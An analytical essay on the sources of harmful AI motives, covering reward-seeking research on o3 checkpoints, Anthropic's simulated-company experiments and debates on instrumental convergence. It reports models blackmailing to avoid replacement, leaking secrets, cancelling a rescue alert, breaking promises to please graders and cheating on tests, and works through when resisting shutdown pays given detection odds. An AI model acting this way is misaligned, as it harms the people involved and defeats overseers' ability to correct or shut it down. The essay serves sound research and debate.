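A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, most of it written by people. To predict what a jealous husband or a politician facing defeat will do next, it has to learn how people act out of fear, pride and revenge. It may therefore pick up the patterns of evolved motives without having evolved. The text also includes science fiction in which computers fight to stay switched on.

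A model that has learned such patterns may have no tendency to act on them, even if it can write a blackmail letter for a novelist. Human writing also contains many examples of kindness, patience and respect for the law, so imitation could make a model gentler as easily as more dangerous. If a harmful pattern comes from imitation, we would expect it to appear mainly in situations that resemble those in the training text. A motive that no longer depends on imitation should persist more when the situation changes.

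Later training can strengthen what the text has taught. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate how a system's starting traits affect its later training, including what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A behaviour the system already tries frequently has more chances to earn a reward than a rare one, so it can spread faster even if the two are equally good. This makes it hard to treat imitation and reward as separate sources of harmful aims.

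### How reward can create a motive

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually automatic) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for this process that resemble the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A way of solving a problem spreads if it has an advantage over the average. Otherwise it can die out, even if it gives correct answers.

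Training selects among behaviours within one model, and models don't compete to reproduce. This is a form of domestication, because developers choose the grader that scores the behaviours. But the grader can reward only what it checks, and the model may acquire a different aim from the one rewarded. An animal spits out a bitter berry to avoid the taste, although selection favoured this behaviour because it avoids poison. Similarly, a grader might reward working code and produce a model that aims to satisfy graders.

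Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint project with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during training. One such trait may be reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

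An invented example shows why. Suppose each kind of task has its own narrow trick, while reward-seeking works in all of them. Each time a strategy earns a reward, training increases its weight by 10%. The 100 rounds of training are divided equally among the kinds of task. The table shows the final weight of reward-seeking relative to each narrow trick.

| Kinds of task | If reward-seeking starts 100 times weaker | If it starts 10,000 times weaker |
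|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 114 | 1.1 |

Reward-seeking never catches up when there is only one kind of task. With 50 kinds, each trick earns only two rewards while reward-seeking earns 100, so reward-seeking overtakes the tricks even from a very weak start. In the *Physics of RL* model, too, more varied training can make up for a lower initial chance of reward-seeking.

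However, honestly trying to do what people ask also works across many kinds of task, so varied training should favour it too, as long as the grader rewards it. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only when the grader makes mistakes, for example by giving full marks to a program that passes the tests but doesn't do what the user needed.

### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to serve its users whenever the grader and the users want the same thing. To tell these models apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gave models false beliefs about what the grader and the users wanted. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

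The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They used this method instead of telling the model what the grader wanted because a capable model might not believe them or might recognize a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

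| Version of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed. When given none of the invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It became much more honest only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

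The researchers found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less during training when the conflict was between two of the others, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

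Imitation is a poor explanation for these results. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on that information, so they contained no behaviour for the models to copy. The versions also came from the same training run, so the human writing they first learned from can't by itself explain the change between them. That writing may still be where they got the idea of pleasing a grader.

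The results are therefore good evidence for a trained motive, but they don't show what kind. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it as a means to something else, such as keeping training from changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues say their test can't distinguish these two motives. They also studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

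Two other findings support the link between reward and motive. The first involves two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards that led them to cheat on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models conflicting beliefs about how to write a piece of code and measured how far they shifted towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33 before it learned to cheat, and 15 points in the other, up from 2. The second finding comes from an Anthropic experiment on its model Claude Fable 5, similar to those that silenced cells in mouse brains. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training.

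METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation calculated scores. This behavior could reflect a motive acquired in training or just reasoning about how to do well.

A desire to please a grader is unlike rage or the desire for rank, and it might do no harm if the grader were good enough. But it counts against Zador and LeCun's claim that AI's makers can give it whatever goals they choose. OpenAI presumably did not want a model that breaks promises to get a better score. LeCun could reply that developers can always improve the grader, and the late version did become honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty. But that honesty might disappear if the model believed that no one was grading it, or that the grader would reward something else.

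### Blackmail in simulated companies

The experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) come closer to what people usually mean by a destructive AI. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers, each playing Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main scenario, Alex learns from company emails that an executive plans to replace it later that day and is having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail would seem to be the only way to stop the replacement.

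They varied two possible reasons for doing harm. One was the threat of replacement, and the other was a conflict between the company's plans and a goal they had given the model, which was usually to serve American interests. To test a conflict of goals without a threat, they used a second scenario, in which the model could leak secret military blueprints to a rival company that seemed to share its goal. The emails included a guarantee that nobody would replace or restrict the model. The table shows how many times some of the models did harm in 100 trials of each condition.

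| Model | Blackmail, with both a threat and a conflict of goals | Blackmail, with only a threat | Leaking secrets, with only a conflict of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When the scenario contained neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked secrets, and only in one trial. The models therefore did harm when the scenario gave them a reason to, and were not prone to use whatever secrets they found.

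The reasons seem to have differed between models. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed the executive when its replacement had the same goals, but usually did when the replacement's goals were opposed to its own. We would expect this from an agent reasoning about how to achieve its goal, because a replacement with the same goal would carry on the work. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of trials, even though no one had given it a goal and the emails described its replacement as an improved system with the same priorities. That is harder to explain as sound reasoning about how to achieve a goal. The cause could be a trained motive for self-preservation or a pattern copied from stories. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others questioned whether the replacement shared their goals, or assumed that shutting down a useful assistant must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspects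 that several of these factors contributed.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs, each of which conflicted with the company's plans. The model leaked secrets at least occasionally under all eight. This supports the view that the model was reasoning about means, which predicts that very different goals can lead to the same harmful act. But the rate ranged from 84% when the goal was individual autonomy to 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. Reasoning about means could explain this range, since leaking secrets would conflict with the ethical goal. Imitation could also explain it, if the model was playing a principled character in one case and a rebel in the other.

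In the most extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. When the models faced both a threat and a conflict of goals, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94% of trials and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did. The researchers excluded models that had cancelled alerts in more than 1% of trials when they had no reason to let the executive die, since those models might have misunderstood the scenario. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived.

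The models' written reasoning often read like a calculation, and some models described blackmail as unethical but chose it anyway as the most effective option. This is weaker evidence of reasoning about means than it seems, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and a model imitating a ruthless character would write much the same thing.

When Claude Opus 4 faced both a threat and a conflict, rules that included not using people's private affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Similar instructions reduced leaking from 96% to 75%. Such obvious rules therefore helped, but they weren't the dependable safeguard that LeCun had in mind. These figures are for models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

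### Were the models playing a role?

The blackmail scenario is structured like a thriller, with emails that present an affair, a deadline and a threat to the assistant close together and leave only one way out. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must later go off. A model that has learned from many stories may have used the affair because it seemed to fit the plot. If so, the high blackmail rates reflect the models' skill at continuing stories rather than a desire to survive.

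Anthropic's reply is based on another experiment, in which the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real or a test.

| What the model concluded | Share of 500 trials | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |

The model blackmailed people far less often when it said it was in a test. If it had blackmailed them only because it recognized a fictional exercise, it should have done so more often in those cases. Anthropic concludes that artificial scenarios may understate how often models would do harm in real situations.

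This is evidence against only the simplest version of the role-play reading. A model fully playing a character in a thriller might also say the danger is real, because the character would believe it. The researchers also did not control whether the model concluded that the situation was real, so whatever led it to that conclusion in some trials may also have made blackmail more likely. A better test would use the method of Højmark and colleagues, who suggest that it could help in studies where models might recognize a test. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that companies use such scenarios only as tests, train another to believe that the scenarios are real, and compare how often each resorts to blackmail.

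The behaviour would be harmful even if the models were role-playing, because an agent with a real email account would send a real threat. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use when it published the study. Knowing why the models behaved this way would still help predict when to expect it. If they were imitating stories, harm should be most likely in dramatic situations and rare in routine office work. If they were reasoning about how to achieve their goals, it could happen wherever harm was useful and they expected to get away with it.

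### Why the sources are hard to separate

Anthropic's control conditions show that threats and conflicting goals caused the harm, but they don't show how. Three different explanations all predict that removing the threat will stop the blackmail. If the model was reasoning about means to its goal, it no longer has a practical reason for blackmail. If it was imitating stories, the scenario no longer has the plot that leads to blackmail. If it had acquired a motive for self-preservation in training, it no longer has anything to resist.

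Researchers would learn more by changing one possible source at a time.

| Experiment | If the harm comes from imitation | If it comes from a trained motive | If it comes from reasoning about means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stories about blackmail and rebellious machines from the text a model learns from | Harm becomes much rarer | Little change | Little change |
| Compare versions from before and after training with rewards | Similar rates | Rates change with the training | Rates rise only if the model gets better at planning |
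| Keep the drama, but make it clear that the harmful act can't help the model's goal | Harm continues | Harm continues if the act still serves the trained motive | Harm stops |

The first experiment is very expensive because it requires retraining a large model from the beginning. The second is close to what Højmark and colleagues did, which is why their results are more informative about the source of a motive than Anthropic's are. Outside researchers can rarely run it because developers seldom share versions of a model from the middle of training. The third is cheap, but it depends on the model believing that harm would be useless.

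Even these experiments might give mixed results. A model could learn about blackmail from novels, get better at planning because training rewards it, and then use both when someone gives it a goal that conflicts with the goals of the organization using it. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still lists whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default as one of its central research questions.

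## What each explanation implies for instrumental convergence

Nobody can yet say reliably what goals today's AI systems have, let alone what goals later ones will have, so many people reason from humans, the most capable agents they know. The inferences we can draw about AI from human history depend on which explanation of human destructiveness is right.

### From humans to machines

If intelligence itself makes agents destructive, the human record is direct evidence about AI, and a machine more intelligent than people should also be more dangerous. But most of the evidence is against the simple form of this explanation. For example, men with higher test scores have fewer convictions for violence, and Europeans killed one another less often as their knowledge grew.

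If evolved drives cause human destructiveness, we can infer little from humans about agents without those drives. Zador and LeCun go further and conclude that such agents would have no reason to dominate anyone. That doesn't follow, because they could be dangerous for other reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom's theoretical argument for instrumental convergence never relied on human drives.

Some illustrative numbers show how little the human record matters in this case. Suppose that someone who hasn't yet considered human history gives a 30% chance to the claim that capable agents tend to seek power over others whatever their goals. If the claim is true, a history as destructive as ours is very likely, say 90%. If it is false, evolved drives could easily have produced the same history, say with 80% probability. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

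0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

| What explains the human record | Chance of such a history if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly intelligence | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Mostly evolved drives | 90% | 80% | 33% |

Someone who switches from the first row to the second should become much less worried, but should only return to roughly the original 30%. Zador and LeCun's argument, if correct, removes a reason to fear AI but doesn't give a reason to think it is safe. The 30% has to be based on something else, such as the theory of instrumental convergence or experiments on AI systems.

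If destruction takes both motive and capacity, the danger from an AI system depends on its goals, because greater ability increases their effect. A capable system wouldn't be safe just because it lacked hostile drives. The settlers who exterminated the moa, for example, only wanted food. To be safe, a capable AI would have to care about people, accept limits that protect them, or have goals so modest that people were never an obstacle to them.

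### The work that drives do

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the argument from evolution in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. Fear helps a person avoid an oncoming truck, but a robot without fear also has to avoid it, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed. Similarly, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a machine can have reason to gather them without being greedy. A chess program can likewise beat a human player without feeling competitive. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the danger "arises from the work, not from the reason the work is done".

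Instrumental convergence is a good reason to doubt that an agent without drives must be harmless. But human drives also serve functions that a machine may not need.

| Human drive | What it probably did for our ancestors | Would a machine with an ordinary goal need to do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of injury and death | Kept them alive | Yes, while its goal requires it to keep running |
| Greed for food and goods | Protected them against shortages | Yes, if more resources would help |
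| Desire for revenge | Discouraged others from harming them | Only if others could harm it and might be deterred |
| Desire for rank | Won them food, allies and mates | Partly, since rank can bring resources |
| Sexual jealousy | Kept men from raising other men's children | No |

Many ordinary murders come from the causes in the last three rows. Young men kill each other over insults, and husbands kill wives who try to leave. An AI would have few reasons to do either. Wars over land and the extinction of species depend more on the causes in the first two rows, where Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is strongest. So an AI could lack most of the motives behind ordinary murders and still have some of the reasons behind the largest harms people have done.

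### Drives as stored strategies

Boudry, who compared AI development to animal domestication, criticizes instrumental convergence in an essay for the website Human Progress. He points out that people pursue status, sex, safety, food and friendship because these aims tended to help our ancestors reproduce. Natural selection in effect turned useful strategies into motives, so animals could follow them without working out why they helped. He thinks people project these evolved goals onto machines that have no such history.

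The same fact can also support instrumental convergence. If a strategy was useful enough for natural selection to turn it into a drive, an agent that reasons about how to achieve its goals might also discover it. A drive would then be evidence that the strategy is widely useful, especially if the drive appears in animals that live in very different ways.

Avoiding injury and gathering food pass this test easily, since animals from worms to whales do both. Killing members of the same species does much worse on it, because such killing is rare in some very successful groups of mammals, such as bats and hares. The chimpanzees at Ngogo gained territory by killing their neighbours, while bonobos share food with theirs.

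Zador made a similar point in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He compared Russell's coffee robot to someone who has to find two numbers that add up to 4 and chooses 642 and −638, which is correct but strange. Zador thinks people focus on killing as a solution because humans so often resort to it, although it isn't especially common in nature.

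Most animals don't solve most problems by killing rivals. But some peaceful species may refrain because killing is dangerous, not because they have no reason to kill. A hare that tried to kill another hare would risk injury for very little gain, and even chimpanzees attack mostly when they greatly outnumber the victim. A very capable machine might face less risk in attacking people. It could also displace people without fighting them, as one species can displace another that needs the same land.

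The animal record is also limited because natural selection has tested strategies in millions of ways of life, but always by how many descendants they leave. That standard is open-ended, because more descendants are always better, and competitive, because one family's gain is often another's loss. The strategies that worked for animals are therefore a better guide to what a machine would do if told to make as much money as possible, which is a similar goal, than if told to fetch a single cup of coffee.

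### Are instrumental goals weaker?

LeCun accepts that machines may have instrumental goals, but in the 2019 debate he claimed that these are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". If they weren't weaker, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate? He seems to reason that orangutans are clever enough to see the advantages of domination, so if they don't pursue it, its usefulness alone must be only a weak motive for them.

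A simpler explanation is that apes feeding alone on scattered fruit gain little from dominating other apes.

People pursue purely instrumental goals for decades, such as paying into a pension, which nobody does by instinct. LeCun himself relied on the strength of such goals when he argued that laws control behaviour by giving people instrumental goals, such as not stealing in order to avoid punishment. If instrumental goals can keep most people from stealing, they are strong enough to affect a machine's behaviour too.

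LeCun is right in a more limited sense, because an instrumental goal can't be worth more than the goal it serves. For the coffee robot, resisting shutdown is worth at most the value of the coffee, whereas a man bent on revenge may pursue it until he has lost everything else. An instrumental goal should therefore be easier to remove than one pursued for its own sake, by changing the situation so that it no longer serves the final goal. But instrumental goals often look weak in people because other drives compete with them, as when a dieter gets hungry. A machine that never felt hunger, fatigue or fear would have nothing pulling it away from its plan unless its developers had built in something that did.

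### Russell's gorillas

Russell calls the danger the gorilla problem. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. If machines became much more intelligent than people, our survival might depend on them in the same way.

The gorilla comparison assumes that superior intelligence brings control. This is broadly true of humans and gorillas, although people gained control through numbers, tools and knowledge built up over generations. A lone person in a forest has little control over a gorilla. Machines far more intelligent than any one person could still depend on people for electricity and repairs, at least at first.

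The gorilla comparison also assumes that the more capable side will want things that conflict with the other side's interests, and that the weaker side can't influence those wants. The second assumption is the weaker one, because developers design AI systems, train them and choose which ones to copy, while gorillas had no such control over humans. How much this control helps depends on how reliably developers can give a system the goals they intend.

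Pinker, whom Boudry quotes in the Human Progress essay, objects to such comparisons. He says that no law of nature turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and that women are a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for conquest. But few of the people who harmed gorillas wanted to conquer them. They cleared forest for farms, dug mines and hunted for meat, and women as well as men use the crops and metals. Boudry adds that women, though less inclined to conquest, still want to survive and won't let others rewrite their goals. Survival and protecting one's goals from change are both on Omohundro's list of instrumental goals.

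People have also paid guards and vets to keep mountain gorillas alive. Our greater ability gave us power over the gorillas, but it didn't determine how we would use that power. Russell's comparison is therefore much better evidence that people's survival could come to depend on machines than that machines would destroy people.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about instrumental convergence often move from a modest claim to an alarming one without justifying the step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that some things would help with most goals, that agents will pursue those things, and that agents will pursue them far enough to cause a catastrophe. A slightly different division is more useful for the question of human destructiveness.

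| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents seek means, such as survival and resources | These things help with most goals, and agents choose them even at some cost |
| Agents seek power over people | Controlling people often serves an agent's goals better than trading with them or leaving them alone |
| Agents destroy people | Agents want power or resources enough to accept this result, and are able to bring it about |

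Suppose someone is 90% confident of the first claim, thinks the second has a 40% chance if the first is true, and gives the third a 25% chance if the second is true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 9%, so proving the first claim doesn't come close to proving the third. But a 9% chance of destroying people is alarmingly high, and showing that catastrophe isn't inevitable doesn't justify ignoring that risk. The calculation also leaves out destruction that could happen without the second claim, as a side effect of gathering resources.

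### What Turner and colleagues proved

The best-known mathematical results concern the first claim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) aims to clarify the dispute between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and those, such as LeCun and Zador, who see this fear as anthropomorphism. It uses Markov decision processes, as Russell did, but examines what the best behaviour would usually be across the many rewards an agent might have, rather than for one fixed reward.

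They define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible rewards. An agent with more usable options has more power, as one of their examples shows. The agent can enter a shutdown state or one of two small rooms, and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent is stuck with a single reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can stay in the better of two states, which averages 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent must leave one of them after a single step. The power there is about 0.59 if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before.

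Turner and colleagues proved that if one situation offers a copy of every option in another, and perhaps more, it gives at least as much power under most reward functions. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an action that leads to the larger set of options is at least as likely to be the best one. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and swap the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions will favour the larger set as the smaller.

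A simplified case shows how this applies to shutdown. A patient agent can switch itself off, or stay on and then permanently choose outcome A or outcome B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to being off, A and B. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from instead of two, being off would be best in 1% of the possible assignments.

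This is a real result, and it doesn't rely on human psychology. But it is about agents that behave optimally, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to many agents that don't behave optimally. The extension depends on an agent being retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it to different outcomes. Neither result shows which goals training produces. An agent can also have power in this sense, meaning many options, without controlling anyone.

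### Gallow on random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that even the first claim is mostly false for an agent whose desires are random. He begins by separating what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he says, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, a machine that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its intelligence, because that would delay the milk.

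Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. He finds only three biases, toward actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her present desires, and actions that give her more choices later.

The third bias is easiest to see in a game where Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she has no reason to like the first better than the rest, it has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so she will wait on the first day 90% of the time.

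Gallow points out that this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game, and she gets the same choice again each time she plays and survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing gives her more possible choices later. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly choose neither.

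The best reply appeared in a comment on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* The commenter argued that Gallow was comparing whole plans when he should have compared first steps. Suppose an agent has ten steps to move a dial as far as it can in the direction it prefers. Each ordinary step moves the dial 1 unit, but if the agent spends its first step getting better tools, each later step moves it 10. The dial can then move 90 units instead of 10, so the agent should get the tools whether it wants to go left or right. Yet half of all agents will prefer the plan "ten small steps left" to the plan "get tools, then nine large steps right", and the other half will prefer the second plan. Gallow's result about pairs of plans is therefore compatible with nearly every agent starting in the same way.

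Earlier in the exchange, the commenter had proposed a more realistic example, and Gallow had replied that it involved two opposing biases. More plans would begin with better technology, but those plans would also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Both biases depend on how Gallow models desires. His random desires value each possible history of the world independently, so Sia could love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one with 1,001. It also means she might play Russian roulette just because it leads to more possible histories. A goal that anyone would deliberately give a machine assigns similar value to similar outcomes, so tools and energy help with many such goals. But Gallow is right that acquiring either one has drawbacks, and that we can't say how often an agent will accept them without knowing more about its goals and situation.

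Other philosophers question assumptions that precede this mathematics. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what "promoting" a goal means. The choice of account could matter a great deal. If anything that makes success more likely promotes a goal, a robot with a 99.9% chance of delivering coffee still has some reason to seize a power station to raise that chance to 99.99%. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If so, goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, is in doubt, although an agent might still protect its goals without being irrational.

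### When power over people would pay

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the argument more support. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results, taking into account the probability of each. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. But real choices rarely meet this condition, because almost every action rules out some results.

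Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all choices and predict which ones such agents will make. His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, with the power to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten possible outcomes, the average results are as follows.

| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Making one outcome more likely |
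|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't say which option is more powerful without knowing which kind of agent we are facing. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

This problem disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no other position serves it better. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so agents with very different goals might take large risks to get it.

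How large a risk an agent should take to gain control depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it can expect 0.5 by cooperating, it should try only if its chance of success is above 50%, and if it can expect 0.95, only if its chance is above 95%. An AI whose goals people already largely satisfy therefore has much less reason to take control, even if it has no affection for them. This protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable, because its chance of success rises.

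Power for an AI doesn't always mean less power for people. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. If they are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, each has absolute power over the order. But if they want different toppings and none will give way, one person's control comes at the expense of the others. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others, which must be established to support the second claim.

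Fear of retaliation can sometimes restrain rivals, such as states that want power and have terrible weapons. In a reply to critics, *AI Survival Stories* argues that deterrence requires opponents of roughly comparable strength and may fail against machines far more powerful than people. It adds that, over thousands of years, even states pose a serious risk of causing extinction.

### From power to destruction

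Thorstad argues that none of this establishes the third claim. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful and still not want it if people would die as a result. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to know that the AI cared very little about those deaths, or wanted something else so much that it outweighed them.

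He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where an agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. In the simplified case above, a running agent had 99 outcomes to choose from. If Dreamland has 9,900 states, the same counting implies that about 99% of agents would choose to go there.

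If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy solution. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents would do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which seems right. That answer makes Turner and colleagues' theorems much less useful for predicting how real systems will behave. But it doesn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's example, in which the robot avoids the truck because being smashed would stop it from fetching coffee, however many states there are.

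Another problem is that swapping rewards between states can produce goals an agent was unlikely to develop. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random either. Thorstad thinks a highly intelligent system with reasonably good training could learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off.

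Thorstad challenges Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. The answer is good evidence that a language model doesn't have to take an instruction as literally as Russell's imaginary system does. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do, since some models in Anthropic's experiments described blackmail as unethical and then chose it.

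Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that catastrophe is likely. His comparison with an ordinary law-abiding person also shows that an AI would be safe if it cared about things besides its task. Experiments can test whether training reliably produces such concern, and the evidence so far is mixed.

### Boudry's limited goals

In his Human Progress essay, Boudry argues that developers can avoid the problem by giving AI only limited goals. A chess program doesn't resist when someone unplugs it just before checkmate, because its goal covers only the game. He proposes that every AI pursue its task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. Developers could also set the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

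Boudry's chess program is a weak example because it has no information about being unplugged. Omohundro's chess robot had reason to protect itself because it could foresee being unplugged and act to prevent it. Boudry's example does show that having a goal isn't enough to make a system resist shutdown, and that the system must also understand its situation. But companies want agents with that understanding because such agents are more useful.

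The rule against resistance would help, but how much depends on how likely developers are to notice the resistance. Suppose an agent expects people to shut it down with probability *p* before it finishes a task worth *V*. If it resists successfully, developers find out with probability *q*, in which case they take away the whole reward. On average, obeying is worth (1 − *p*)*V* and resisting is worth (1 − *q*)*V*, so the agent does better by resisting whenever *q* is less than *p*.

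| Chance of shutdown | Chance that developers notice resistance | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | Obey |
| 10% | 5% | Resist |
| 95% | 90% | Resist |

In the last row, even very good monitoring fails, because an agent that is almost certain to be shut down has little to lose. The rule works less well as shutdown becomes more likely, and is weakest once people have decided on it. Developers could improve the rule by rewarding the agent for allowing a shutdown, so that it loses nothing by obeying. They would then have to make sure the agent had no reason to provoke a shutdown.

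Few developers would disagree with Boudry that it would be foolish to design an AI that resists its makers, but developers don't always choose the right objective. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that skilled engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun saw it as an example of companies correcting their mistakes. Both were right, but Facebook's engineers were changing a system that could not foresee the correction or act to prevent it.
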